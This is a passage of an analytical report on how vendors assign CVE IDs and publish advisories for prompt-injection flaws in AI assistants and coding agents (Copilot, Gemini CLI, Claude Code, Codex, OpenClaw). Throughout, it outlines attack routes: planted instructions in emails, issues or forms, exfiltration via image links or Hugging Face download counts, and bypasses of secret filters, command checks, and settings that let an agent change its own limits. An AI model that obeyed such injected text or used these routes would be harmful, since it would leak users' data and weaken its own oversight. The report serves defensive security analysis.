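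Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs published its report. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft said that the flaw was fully mitigated, that users did not need to do anything, and that the purpose of the CVE was transparency. Microsoft also reported no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

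Customers also could have done little to protect themselves before the fix. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, and thought it very likely that any organisation using Copilot had been at risk. The service remained vulnerable for about four months after Microsoft learned of the attack, and for an unknown time before that.

### What the EchoLeak record contains

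GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the full CVE Record, which lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product and has a dash in place of a version number. The tag "exclusively-hosted-service" marks the flaw as one that existed only on the vendor's servers. According to the record's one-sentence description, "Ai command injection" let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record gives no date for the fix and does not mention email.

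Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 under CVSS, while the NVD's analysts scored it 7.5. They agreed on how easy the attack was, but only Microsoft judged that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could tamper slightly with data. Microsoft's view of the reach seems closer to Ravia's account, in which an outside email drew on mailboxes, files and chats. Still, the 1.8-point gap comes from different judgments of the same attack, so small differences in score between two assistants mean little.

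Microsoft classified the weakness as CWE-74, which covers many kinds of injection, so a search for CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, will miss one of the best-known cases. Ravia argues for narrower categories. Naming stack overflows, a subtype of buffer overflow, let programmers develop a specific defence against them, and Ravia hopes that the term "scope violation" will help in the same way.

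The record also produces odd results in tools designed for installed software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In mid-November 2026 it still gave EchoLeak a probability of about 7%, higher than roughly 94% of scored flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the service 18 months earlier. A security team that ranks its work by this score needs to check first for the hosted-service tag.

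### Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building custom agents. In November 2025, Capsule Security found that an outsider could attack such an agent through a SharePoint form. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), text in the form could trigger the agent's connected actions and make it email customer data to the attacker.

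Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December, patched the service on 15 January 2026 and published a record, CVE-2026-21520, a week later. That record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has the hosted-service tag and no version number, and its description mentions neither forms nor prompt injection. Capsule did not publish its findings until April, so for almost three months customers who read the record could not tell that agents connected to public forms needed a closer look than those only employees could reach.

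VentureBeat covered the findings in April under the headline *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. The headline seems to refer to Capsule's original test, in which a safety mechanism flagged the request but the data still got out. There is no sign that anyone got past the patch. The article argues more broadly that patches alone cannot end this kind of attack. An agent that reads a form and can send email keeps both abilities after the fix, so its owner may have to remove one of them.

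An earlier fix to Copilot Studio partly supports this argument. In 2025 the security company Zenity reported another injection that leaked data, and Microsoft fixed it within two months. Zenity's researchers wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance that their prompts no longer worked, but that the fix seemed to be mainly a classifier that blocked their particular text. They inferred this from testing, because Microsoft had not given them details. If they were right, a reworded attack might still work.

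### Microsoft's policy and the uses of a record

Cloud providers used to stay silent about flaws they had fixed unless customers needed to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) changed this for Microsoft's services, and since June 2024 the company has committed to issuing CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers don't need to act. Microsoft cites clause 4.2.2 of the CNA rules, noting that the word "or" makes significant harm a sufficient reason for a CVE ID, even if no customer has to act.

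"Critical" here refers to Microsoft's own severity scale, not to a CVSS score of at least 9.0. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the Copilot Studio flaw as critical on that scale, with a CVSS score of 7.5. A customer cannot tell from CVSS alone which cloud flaws Microsoft will publish.

The vulnerability analyst who writes as avleonov asked at the time what good such an ID does if the vendor has already fixed the service for everyone. One use is to identify the flaw unambiguously. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak is almost identical to the one in its June 2026 advisory *CVE-2026-42824*, which covers a different Copilot flaw. Without the numbers, an auditor who asked about "the Copilot information disclosure problem" could get an answer about the wrong flaw.

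Customers can also use a record to check for past exposure. Suppose a law firm used Copilot throughout the spring of 2025. The fix in May protected its documents from then on but could not recover anything already stolen. The firm might search its old email for suspicious instructions and review whatever logs it kept of Copilot's answers and network requests. It may also need to tell its clients or insurer what it found. Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw is reassuring, but Microsoft holds most of the evidence. Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen at most an apparently broken link or image.

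A fix on the vendor's servers may still leave some customers with something to clean up. In December 2025 Varonis reported a set of flaws in Copilot that it called CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, when a user asked for a summary, a malicious web page could place instructions in Copilot's permanent memory of that user, and those instructions would survive a password change. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its servers under CVE-2026-24301. Unless Microsoft also deleted any planted memories, affected users would still have to find and remove them.

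National agencies can also attach advice to a CVE ID. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to review links, connections and permissions, even though Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it covers, CVE-2026-42824. These steps limit what a similar attack could reach.

CVE counts are least reliable for comparing vendors. The Capsule researchers found a parallel flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, where a stranger could enter instructions in a public sales enquiry form and receive customer records by email. Salesforce patched it, but only the Microsoft flaw received a CVE ID (CSO Online, 2026). A buyer comparing the two by CVE count might wrongly conclude that Salesforce had the safer product. As long as vendors follow different policies on CVE IDs, the counts partly reflect how open each vendor is, which makes the more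 open vendor look worse.

### OpenAI's policy

Under its CVE assignment policy of 20 November 2025, OpenAI generally assigns IDs for flaws in software it distributes, such as a program that users install, and generally does not assign them for "server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). The flaw must also be exploitable and important. OpenAI assigns no IDs for misconfigurations, informational findings or defence-in-depth fixes, which add a layer of protection in case another fails.

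The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, for example by producing forbidden content. Indirect prompt injection differs because a third party attacks the user. The policy does not mention prompt injection by name, and an attack that steals a user's email should count as a security issue because it compromises confidentiality. However, the server-side exclusion will usually apply if the flaw is in ChatGPT's hosted service.

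Excluding defence-in-depth fixes could extend this to installed software. Most fixes for prompt injection add a layer of protection around a model that injected text can still manipulate. A vendor could describe a stricter link filter as an extra precaution or as a repair to a filter that failed, and under OpenAI's policy only the second description leads to a CVE ID. A more useful test would be whether an attacker could take data before the change.

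ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that the security company Radware disclosed in January 2026, shows how the policy works in practice. Hidden instructions in material such as an email could make ChatGPT leak data from accounts the user had connected to it. OpenAI had blocked an earlier Radware attack, ShadowLeak, by limiting how ChatGPT could build web addresses, but ZombieAgent bypassed that limit. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, less than four weeks after publishing the policy. ZombieAgent appears to have no CVE ID, as expected for a flaw on OpenAI's servers.

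Google's Gemini had a similar flaw, which Miggo Security disclosed in January 2026. An attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini could write a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event that the attacker could read. Google fixed the flaw, which also appears to have no CVE ID. A customer who wants to know whether either attack affected its data has to find the researchers' accounts by name.

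OpenAI's policy does not break the CNA rules, because clause 4.2.2 is only a recommendation. But a researcher could argue that the policy is an advance refusal under clause 4.2.1, and that a Root should therefore decide once a flaw is public. OpenAI could answer that the word "generally" in its policy allows exceptions, so it has not refused any particular flaw.

### Silence or a record

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that security teams have limited time, and an alert that requires no action may delay work on one that does. Large hosted services change constantly, so if every small correction to a prompt or filter produced a CVE ID, the important ones would be hard to find. Microsoft partly addresses this problem by limiting its policy to critical flaws and letting customers filter out records that need no action. However, the filter only helps customers whose tools read it,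 as EchoLeak's exploit prediction score shows.

The case for a record is stronger when similar flaws keep returning. On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that start with an email and need no click. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) presents them as a sequel to the 2025 attack. All three got past Microsoft's protections against prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. One again used an image address, this time with Bing making the outside request. In another, Copilot saved a file containing an address that Microsoft's background systems later opened. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the third used Copilot's code sandbox, which could send data out even though Microsoft's documentation described such traffic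 as blocked.

| Flaw | CVE ID | Reported | Fixed | CVE Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | January 2025 | May 2025 | Published 11 June 2025 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Public by 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Still reserved on 3 December 2026 |
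| ReLeak, image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Still reserved on 3 December 2026 |

Microsoft gave each of the three routes its own ID, which fits the CVE Program's test of whether flaws can be fixed independently. Two of the IDs were still reserved when Cato published its findings, meaning Microsoft had set the numbers aside but not yet published the records. Customers had to rely on Cato for information about those two flaws.

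The Cato researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from that conclusion, and it knew of no customers affected by the attacks. But the attacks followed the same basic pattern as EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email directs Copilot to collect private data and send it out. In 2025, Willison had predicted such attacks for any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

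Customers who know this history can decide whether to keep their most sensitive files out of Copilot's reach, limit which agents read outside text, or accept the risk because the assistant is worth it. Microsoft cannot make these decisions for them. The decisions are the "risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier" in clause 4.2.2, and customers need to make them even when they have nothing to install. The clause therefore supports Microsoft's policy for any flaw that let an outsider take customer data.

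Microsoft's records are still too brief for customers to assess past exposure. A customer needs to know when the service was vulnerable, what kind of content carried the instructions and how the data left. The CVE Record for EchoLeak contains none of these details, although Ravia's report explains the last two in detail.

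## Coding agents on GitHub: the same kind of flaw with and without a CVE

Many coding agents run in their customers' GitHub workflows, where the customer can choose which version to use. A CVE Record with a version range is therefore more useful for these agents than for a hosted assistant. In 2026, two groups of researchers showed that text posted by strangers on GitHub could make such agents leak credentials. The first group's findings appear to have no CVE IDs, while the second group's work led to two.

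### Comment and Control

Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review was one of three he published in April with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Another targeted Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues (reports and requests that people post on a repository). The third targeted GitHub Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues a user assigns to it. Guan named the method Comment and Control because both the instructions and the stolen credentials travel through GitHub.

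Anthropic responded by blocking one command, which lists running programs and can reveal their secrets. Guan's account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, but told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle. The agent kept other tools that could reach the same secrets. Guan recommends instead that the developer list the few tools a review needs and that the runtime refuse everything else.

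The Gemini agent posted its full API key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337 and added the protective instructions described earlier.

The Copilot attack took more work, because GitHub had put three checks around the model in ordinary code. The first removed secrets from the environment where the agent's commands ran, but left copies elsewhere in the runtime. The second scanned the agent's changes for secrets, but missed them when the agent changed their format. The third was a firewall that limited where the agent could send data, but it had to let the agent send its work to GitHub. The attacker also needed a user to assign the issue to Copilot. That user would have seen only a harmless request, because GitHub's normal view hid the malicious part.

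GitHub first closed this report as a known issue. Guan then used Copilot's own code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent exactly this. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further. A roadmap GitHub published in March already included tighter limits on secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

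Claw Times, citing The Register, reported that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE ID or a public advisory. Neither seems to have been issued since for the Claude or Copilot findings. Google published an advisory on Gemini CLI nine days after Guan's post, but it credits other researchers and does not mention his attack.

Not every project that used the tool was exposed to the Claude attack. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, which are other people's copies of the repository. Guan notes that some repositories have changed this setting.

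### Novee's findings

Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented the second group of flaws at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026. Meged tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their vendors' own repositories with default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration.

Anthropic patched Claude Code three times in about three months, and Meged found another way to steal secrets after each of the first two patches, according to an attendee's notes on his talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. Claude Code let the agent run certain git commands without approval if they passed 23 checks. The checks treated one git option as harmless text, but git would run its contents as a program. A stranger who opened an issue could therefore run commands and steal every secret in the workflow. Anthropic removed most of the agent's shell access. The Korean journalist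 송 (2026) reports in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* that the git flaw has no CVE ID and no published fixed version.

Claude Code also automatically approved a list of more than 40 read-only commands. A second, shorter list confined commands to the project folder, so a command that was only on the first list could read any file the agent's process could reach. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the list as a security barrier. Meged then showed that the agent could publish the stolen contents in the workflow's run summary. Anthropic blocked that way of publishing them but left the file access in place.

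The third route received CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code's web-fetch tool normally asks permission before it opens an address, but it made an exception for about 98 sites. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and see how often others download them. Injected text could make the agent encode a secret in a series of downloads, and the attacker could decode it from the public download counts. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record, lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163.

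eSecurity Planet links this ID to the whole sequence, including remote code execution. The record covers only the leak through the web-fetch tool, so a security team that looks up the ID will not learn about the more serious flaw from the first round.

A Google advisory, recorded in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), covers two flaws in Gemini CLI. The first was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it when running unattended. A stranger could put a crafted settings file in a pull request and run commands on the host before the sandbox started. The second was that Gemini CLI ignored the customer's list of permitted shell commands in a mode that approves every tool call automatically, so a prompt injection could run any command.

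Researchers at Pillar Security also found a prompt injection attack. According to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*, they reported it in another Google repository on 16 April and demonstrated it on Gemini CLI's own repository four days later. Starting from a public issue, they gained permission to change Gemini CLI's code, which an attacker could have used to reach everyone who installed the program. Google released the advisory and patches by 24 April.

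CVE-2026-12537 followed two months later. The record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes only the settings-file flaw, which an attacker can exploit without influencing the model. That flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The command-list flaw, which depends on prompt injection, seems to have no CVE ID. Since a developer could have fixed either flaw without the other, they should probably have had separate IDs under the CVE Program's test. The missing ID matters little in practice here, because version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws and the record links to the full advisory.

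Meged's attack on Codex exploited a workflow in OpenAI's own repository. The workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder, first with little authority to read a stranger's issue, then with a GitHub credential. The first run could write to a file that the second loaded as its instructions, so the stranger could direct the second run. OpenAI separated the two runs, gave Codex a read-only sandbox and changed its guidance to treat instruction files in a repository as untrusted. It issued no CVE ID or patched version, and 송 reports OpenAI's position that the sandbox had behaved as documented.

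| Finding | Untrusted input | Failing part | Fix | Identifier | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan: Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | No effective limit on tools | One command blocked | None | Changed documentation |
| Guan: Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Instructions meant to protect the agent | More such instructions | None | No advisory reported |
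| Guan: Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | Secret filter, scanner and firewall | Further limits under study | None | No advisory reported |
| Novee: Claude Code, git command | Issue | Checks on shell commands | Most shell access removed | None | No fixed version published |
| Novee: Claude Code, web fetch | Any outside text in the context | List of pre-approved sites | Version 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 | Advisory and CVE Record |
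| Novee: Gemini CLI, settings file | File in the repository | Automatic trust and container launcher | Gemini CLI 0.39.1, GitHub Action 0.1.22 | CVE-2026-12537 | Advisory in April, CVE Record in June |
| Novee: Gemini CLI, command list | Issue | List ignored in automatic mode | Gemini CLI 0.39.1 | Advisory number only | Same advisory |
| Novee: Codex workflow | Issue | Folder shared by two runs | Separate jobs, read-only sandbox | None | New guidance |

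### Why two of the flaws have a version range

A range of affected versions requires a product change that introduced or fixed the flaw. Claude Code 2.1.163 no longer lets the agent reach attackers' pages on Hugging Face through the old exemption, whatever the model proposes. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 now loads a folder's settings only after the customer has marked the folder as trusted. A tester can confirm either change without checking whether a particular text would manipulate the model.

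Anthropic could also have listed a range of affected versions for Claude Code Security Review, ending at the change that blocked the command. That range would have marked every later version as unaffected, although Guan argues that another command exposes the same secrets. If the record had described the flaw as a stranger's ability to steal credentials, it could not have accurately listed a fixed version until Anthropic restricted the agent's tools or removed the secrets.

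The Codex workflow had no range of affected versions because the fault lay in how OpenAI's repository used the program. Other projects may have copied the arrangement, and eSecurity Planet relays the researchers' warning that similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Those projects would have to check their own workflow files for the shared folder, because updating Codex does not separate the runs. OpenAI does assign CVE IDs for faults in Codex itself. 송 (2026) mentions three in *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행*.

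### Does a broken boundary explain the difference?

One possible explanation is that a flaw gets a CVE ID when a security boundary in code fails, and gets none when the model follows planted text. Both of Novee's CVEs fit this explanation. ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers* describes two earlier flaws, found by the security company Check Point, that also fit. In CVE-2025-59536, a repository's settings could override the step that asks for approval before Claude Code uses an MCP server. In CVE-2026-21852, the settings could redirect traffic containing the user's API key before the security checks took effect. Guan's Claude finding fits the no-CVE case, because there was no effective boundary between the pull request title and the shell.

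Severity explains less. Anthropic rated Guan's finding 9.4 and it has no ID, whereas GitHub, the CNA for CVE-2026-54316, scored that flaw only 6.0.

The boundary explanation does not fit Copilot Agent, where Guan got past three checks in code and GitHub assigned no CVE ID. It also does not fit Novee's first Claude Code flaw, in which 23 checks let a dangerous command through. Slides from Black Hat's Asia conference (Black Hat, 2026) suggest that such cases are common. The slides list four reports of command-injection flaws in Claude Code, which led to two CVE IDs. Four such reports on Amazon's Kiro, three on the coding tool Cursor and two on Gemini CLI led to none.

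One exception in the other direction is VulnCheck's record for the REMS chat assistant. The model revealed its hidden instructions when users asked in the right way, but no permission check or sandbox seems to have failed.

The security company Wiz found a flaw called GhostApproval in six coding agents, which allows a closer comparison. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, a malicious repository could contain a file with a harmless name that was actually a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. An agent that edited the harmless-looking file would change the sensitive one. In Claude Code, the model identified where the link led, but the approval prompt showed the user only the harmless name.

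Amazon (CVE-2026-12958) and Cursor (CVE-2026-50549) fixed the flaw in their products. Google also fixed its agent. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Yet it added a warning around the time Wiz published, and versions of Claude Code from 2.1.173 follow the link to find the real file.

Anthropic's argument is weak here, since approval protects users only if they can see what they are approving. The CVE definition also covers implicit security policies, and few users would expect that approving one edit also approves changes to a different file. The argument is somewhat stronger for a flaw that the researcher Kevin Breen published in August. When a developer opens a repository, Claude Code starts the local MCP servers named in the repository's settings. If the developer has already trusted the repository, a malicious pull request can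 use this to run commands on their machine. According to 송, Anthropic considers this intended behavior.

Check Point's CVE-2025-59536 involved much the same feature, but the commands ran before the user consented. Anthropic seems to treat this kind of behavior as a vulnerability only when it happens before consent. This is reasonable if developers understand that trusting a repository also means trusting later changes to its settings, but many may think they are approving only the files they have seen.

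The outcomes fit better with whether the vendor accepts that the part that failed was meant to be a security boundary. GitHub called Copilot's exposure a design limitation, Anthropic said its review tool was not hardened against injection, and OpenAI said its sandbox had worked as documented. None of these findings received a CVE ID. This explanation doesn't fit every case either. Anthropic built the 23 checks to stop dangerous commands and changed the product when they failed, but published no CVE ID for the flaw. The explanation is also hard to apply in advance, because customers may not learn what a vendor regards as a boundary until someone has broken through it.

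Meged advises looking at what a product labels "safe", "read-only" or "pre-approved", and then checking which other part of the program relies on that label. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, quotes a shorter version: "Read the defaults, not the documentation." A customer who checked Claude Code's read-only commands this way could have found a risk that Anthropic did not count as a vulnerability.

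### Customers who pin a version

A GitHub workflow file lists the outside components, called actions, that the workflow uses. The file can specify the newest release of an action or an exact release or commit, which is called pinning. Pinning to a full commit identifier is a sensible precaution because someone who takes over the action's repository cannot change the code that the project has already reviewed. Pinning to a release label gives weaker protection because whoever controls the repository can point the label at different code. With either kind of pin, the project normally doesn't get later security fixes until someone edits the file.

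A project that pinned Claude Code Security Review before Anthropic's change would keep running the old code on each new pull request. Its scanner would have no record to match against the pinned version, and a tool that proposes security updates would have no advisory to act on, so neither would prompt anyone to open a ticket. The maintainers might notice a new release, but they would find nothing in the vulnerability databases to show that it was urgent. CISA also could not add the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities without a CVE ID.

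The Gemini case shows that an advisory can help warn users without a CVE ID. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw scored 10.0 and had no CVE ID. Yet GitLab's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in a database for scanning software components, is dated 24 April, the same day as Google's advisory. The CVE Record appeared two months later, so a scanner using GitLab's database could warn customers earlier than one that relied only on CVE data.

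The GitHub Action and the Gemini CLI program inside it have separate version numbers, so Google's advisory listed affected versions for both. By default the action fetches the newest Gemini CLI, so many customers received the fix without doing anything. A workflow that specifies its own Gemini CLI version stays on that version even if the maintainers have updated the action, so Google told customers with a pinned version to upgrade it.

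A CVE ID is more useful when one company's agent is part of another company's product. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* states that its developer product OpenShift Dev Spaces includes Claude Code 2.1.138, which is in the affected range. A Red Hat customer might not have known that Claude Code was there. Without a shared identifier, the customer would have had to connect Anthropic's flaw to Red Hat's product on their own.

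Even when a flaw has an advisory, updating to the patched version does not always make a workflow safe. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 stops loading a folder's settings when it runs unattended, which breaks some existing workflows. Google lets customers restore the old behaviour by marking the folder as trusted, and tells those who handle strangers' text to harden the workflow as well. A maintainer in a hurry might mark the folder as trusted only to get the workflow running again. The scanner would then close the alert because version 0.39.1 is installed, even though a stranger's settings file could still take effect.

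Pinning can also fail, or leave a customer with no safe version to move to. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* described a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI pin plugins (add-ons from outside developers). The agents did not check that they had loaded the version the customer had approved, so whoever controlled a plugin's source could substitute other code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot.

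Google retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it and told customers to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. A project that stays on Gemini CLI 0.39.1 therefore has the April fixes but will never get a fix for the plugin flaw. The CVE rules recommend IDs even for discontinued products, and a record could be useful because a scanner would keep flagging Gemini CLI until the customer removed it.

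## OpenClaw: many advisories, with prompt injection alone ruled out of scope

OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime that people install on their own computers or servers. Its owner writes to it through a messaging service such as Telegram or Slack, and the agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages to other people. The project started in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute and was renamed OpenClaw in late January 2026. Within weeks it was the most-starred project on GitHub, and it attracted security researchers just as quickly. According to *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026), the project had published 255 security advisories by 10 March.

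Anthropic, Google and GitHub fixed several flaws in their coding agents without publishing anything. OpenClaw's maintainers publish many advisories, but they close reports that show only a prompt injection.

### Whom the project trusts

An OpenClaw installation centres on a gateway, a program that receives messages and sends the model's tool calls to run either on the same machine or on a "node", another device that the owner has paired with the gateway. The owner chooses the model, which may run locally or come from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

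OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, around a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Earlier documentation assumed a single user. Anyone who logs in to the gateway as an operator or can edit its configuration files counts as trusted. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who don't trust one another should run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

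The gateway checks who is connecting and applies the owner's rules about tools. The model is not a trusted party. The documentation tells owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act. It puts the model last because owners should assume someone will manipulate it and should limit the damage in advance.

By default, OpenClaw runs the model's commands on the host without asking for approval, which the documentation calls intentional and not a vulnerability by itself. Owners can turn on approvals and a list of permitted commands, but OpenClaw describes these as guardrails and recommends sandboxes and separate hosts when they need a strong boundary.

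Restricting who can message the agent also gives little protection against indirect prompt injection, because an attacker can put instructions in a web page the agent reads, without ever messaging it.

### How the exclusion became narrower

OpenClaw's early security policy excluded three things from its scope: exposing the gateway to the public internet, using the software in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". The policy still excluded prompt injection in version 2026.2.22, from late February 2026.

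In a later version of the policy, the maintainers said they usually close "Prompt-injection-only chains without a boundary bypass", but they also made a blanket statement that prompt injection was out of scope (OpenClaw). In another version, they dropped that statement and named the boundaries that matter (OpenClaw). The current documentation has the same rule, so a report needs to show that the attack got past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox.

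The maintainers already worked this way before they changed the text. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) lists two records from 19 February for flaws that let outsiders inject instructions into the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. In CVE-2026-24764 the injected instructions came from a Slack channel's description, and in CVE-2026-27001 they came from the name of the folder where OpenClaw was running. In both cases the maintainers could correct how OpenClaw built the prompt.

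The exclusion makes sense for a small project with no budget for paying researchers. OpenClaw's maintainers do not train the models, so they cannot make one ignore planted text, and without the rule anyone could file a new report for each wording that worked. Researchers have to say which limit failed, as Thacker also recommends, so the maintainers have something to repair.

With the default settings, an agent that reads a hostile web page could run a command from it on the owner's machine without bypassing any policy, login or sandbox. Under the current rule, the maintainers would apparently close a report of this attack without action, although it could do more harm than many flaws that have advisories. A runtime with few limits can therefore have few reportable flaws, and each approval step the project adds gives researchers something new to bypass.

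OpenClaw's best defence under the CVE rules is the exception in clause 4.1.3, since the project documents the default plainly. The clause also requires the default to be widely known, which is less clear because so many people installed the program within a few weeks. Excluding prompt injection alone works well for deciding which reports the maintainers should handle, but owners who want to know how dangerous an installation is also need to check its settings.

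### Text with the wrong label

GitHub's advisory identifiers begin with GHSA. OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) covers an injection problem that the maintainers could treat as an ordinary bug. OpenClaw reports events by adding lines that begin with "System:" to the model's context, and it treats these lines as trusted.

When a background command finishes, OpenClaw adds its output to the context for the agent's next turn. OpenClaw was supposed to give this output a lower level of trust, but it skipped this step for commands run on the local machine. If a command processed a file from a stranger, text the stranger controlled could therefore reach the model as a trusted system event.

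A report that a model had obeyed text in a job's output would probably fall under the exclusion. But this report identified a label that the runtime had assigned wrongly, and a programmer can correct that and test the correction without running the model. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.8 and added tests for the boundary. The advisory rates the flaw's severity as high (7.3).

The repair stops an attacker from posing as the system, but the model may still follow the attacker's text even when it is correctly labeled.

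The same mistake existed in several other places. Outside services can send OpenClaw events through hooks, and messages from one kind of hook also received the trusted label. The project published an advisory for this on the same day, 9 April, which GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) records. Another advisory, on 17 April, covered hook names and similar details that outsiders could supply. CIRCL's *GHSA-7G8C-CFR3-VQQR* (2026) describes the fix, which cleans the names and marks the events as untrusted. A third concerned scheduled jobs that an outside event could trigger.

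In that third advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-57R2-H2WJ-G887* (2026), the maintainers write that the flaw can strengthen prompt injection but "does not directly bypass gateway auth, tool policy, or sandboxing". Read literally, their policy would have allowed them to close the report, but they fixed the flaw and published the advisory, so in practice they also treat an accurate trust label as a boundary.

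Ratings for these flaws vary widely. The maintainers rated the scheduled-job flaw low, but its CVE Record, OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026), lists a score of 6.3 (medium). OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026) lists a score of 9.3 (critical) for the flaw in hook names. Some of the difference is justified, because outsiders can reach some of these entry points more easily than others. But how much a trusted label will help an attacker depends on the model, so nobody can tell in advance.

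### A model that could change its own limits

The second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), concerns a tool that lets the agent change the gateway's settings, for example when an owner asks it to switch to a different model. To keep the agent from changing the settings that restrict it, OpenClaw checked each proposed change against a list of protected settings.

The maintainers updated that list by hand and fell behind as OpenClaw gained settings. If an attacker's text reached an agent with access to the tool, the agent could change an unprotected setting that affected which commands it could run or where it sent credentials. The change would survive a restart, so one successful injection could leave the installation more vulnerable to later ones.

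An earlier advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), had reported that the list lacked several settings, including those for the sandbox and for MCP servers. The maintainers responded by adding more settings in version 2026.4.20, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37322 · Npm · Openclaw* records. In version 2026.4.23 they reversed the approach, so the agent can now change only a few harmless settings, mostly to do with prompts and the choice of model. New settings are therefore protected unless a maintainer decides otherwise.

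This repair is more complete than the one for labels. The attacker's text can still cause the model to propose a dangerous change, but the gateway will always reject it. The maintainers rated the flaw 8.8 even though only the owner's agent can use the tool. They reasoned that the model "is not a trusted principal" and that the check was the boundary between the model and the operator. If they had treated the model as trusted, they could have dismissed the report, much as Anthropic dismissed some of Meged's findings.

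VulnCheck assigned the flaw a CVE ID six days after the advisory appeared on 5 May. The CVE record, OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026), classifies the flaw as CWE-184 (incomplete list of disallowed inputs), while the advisory uses CWE-862 (missing authorisation). The label flaw is classified as CWE-501 (mixing trusted and untrusted data). All three classifications are defensible, but a count based on CWE-1427 would miss both flaws.

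### What the patches have in common

The most detailed study of the project's early flaws is by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. It covers 190 advisories from 31 January to 25 February 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, and another 117 followed in eight days while the maintainers were still merging the earlier fixes. (The paper gives the total as 470 in places, but its counts add up to 190.)

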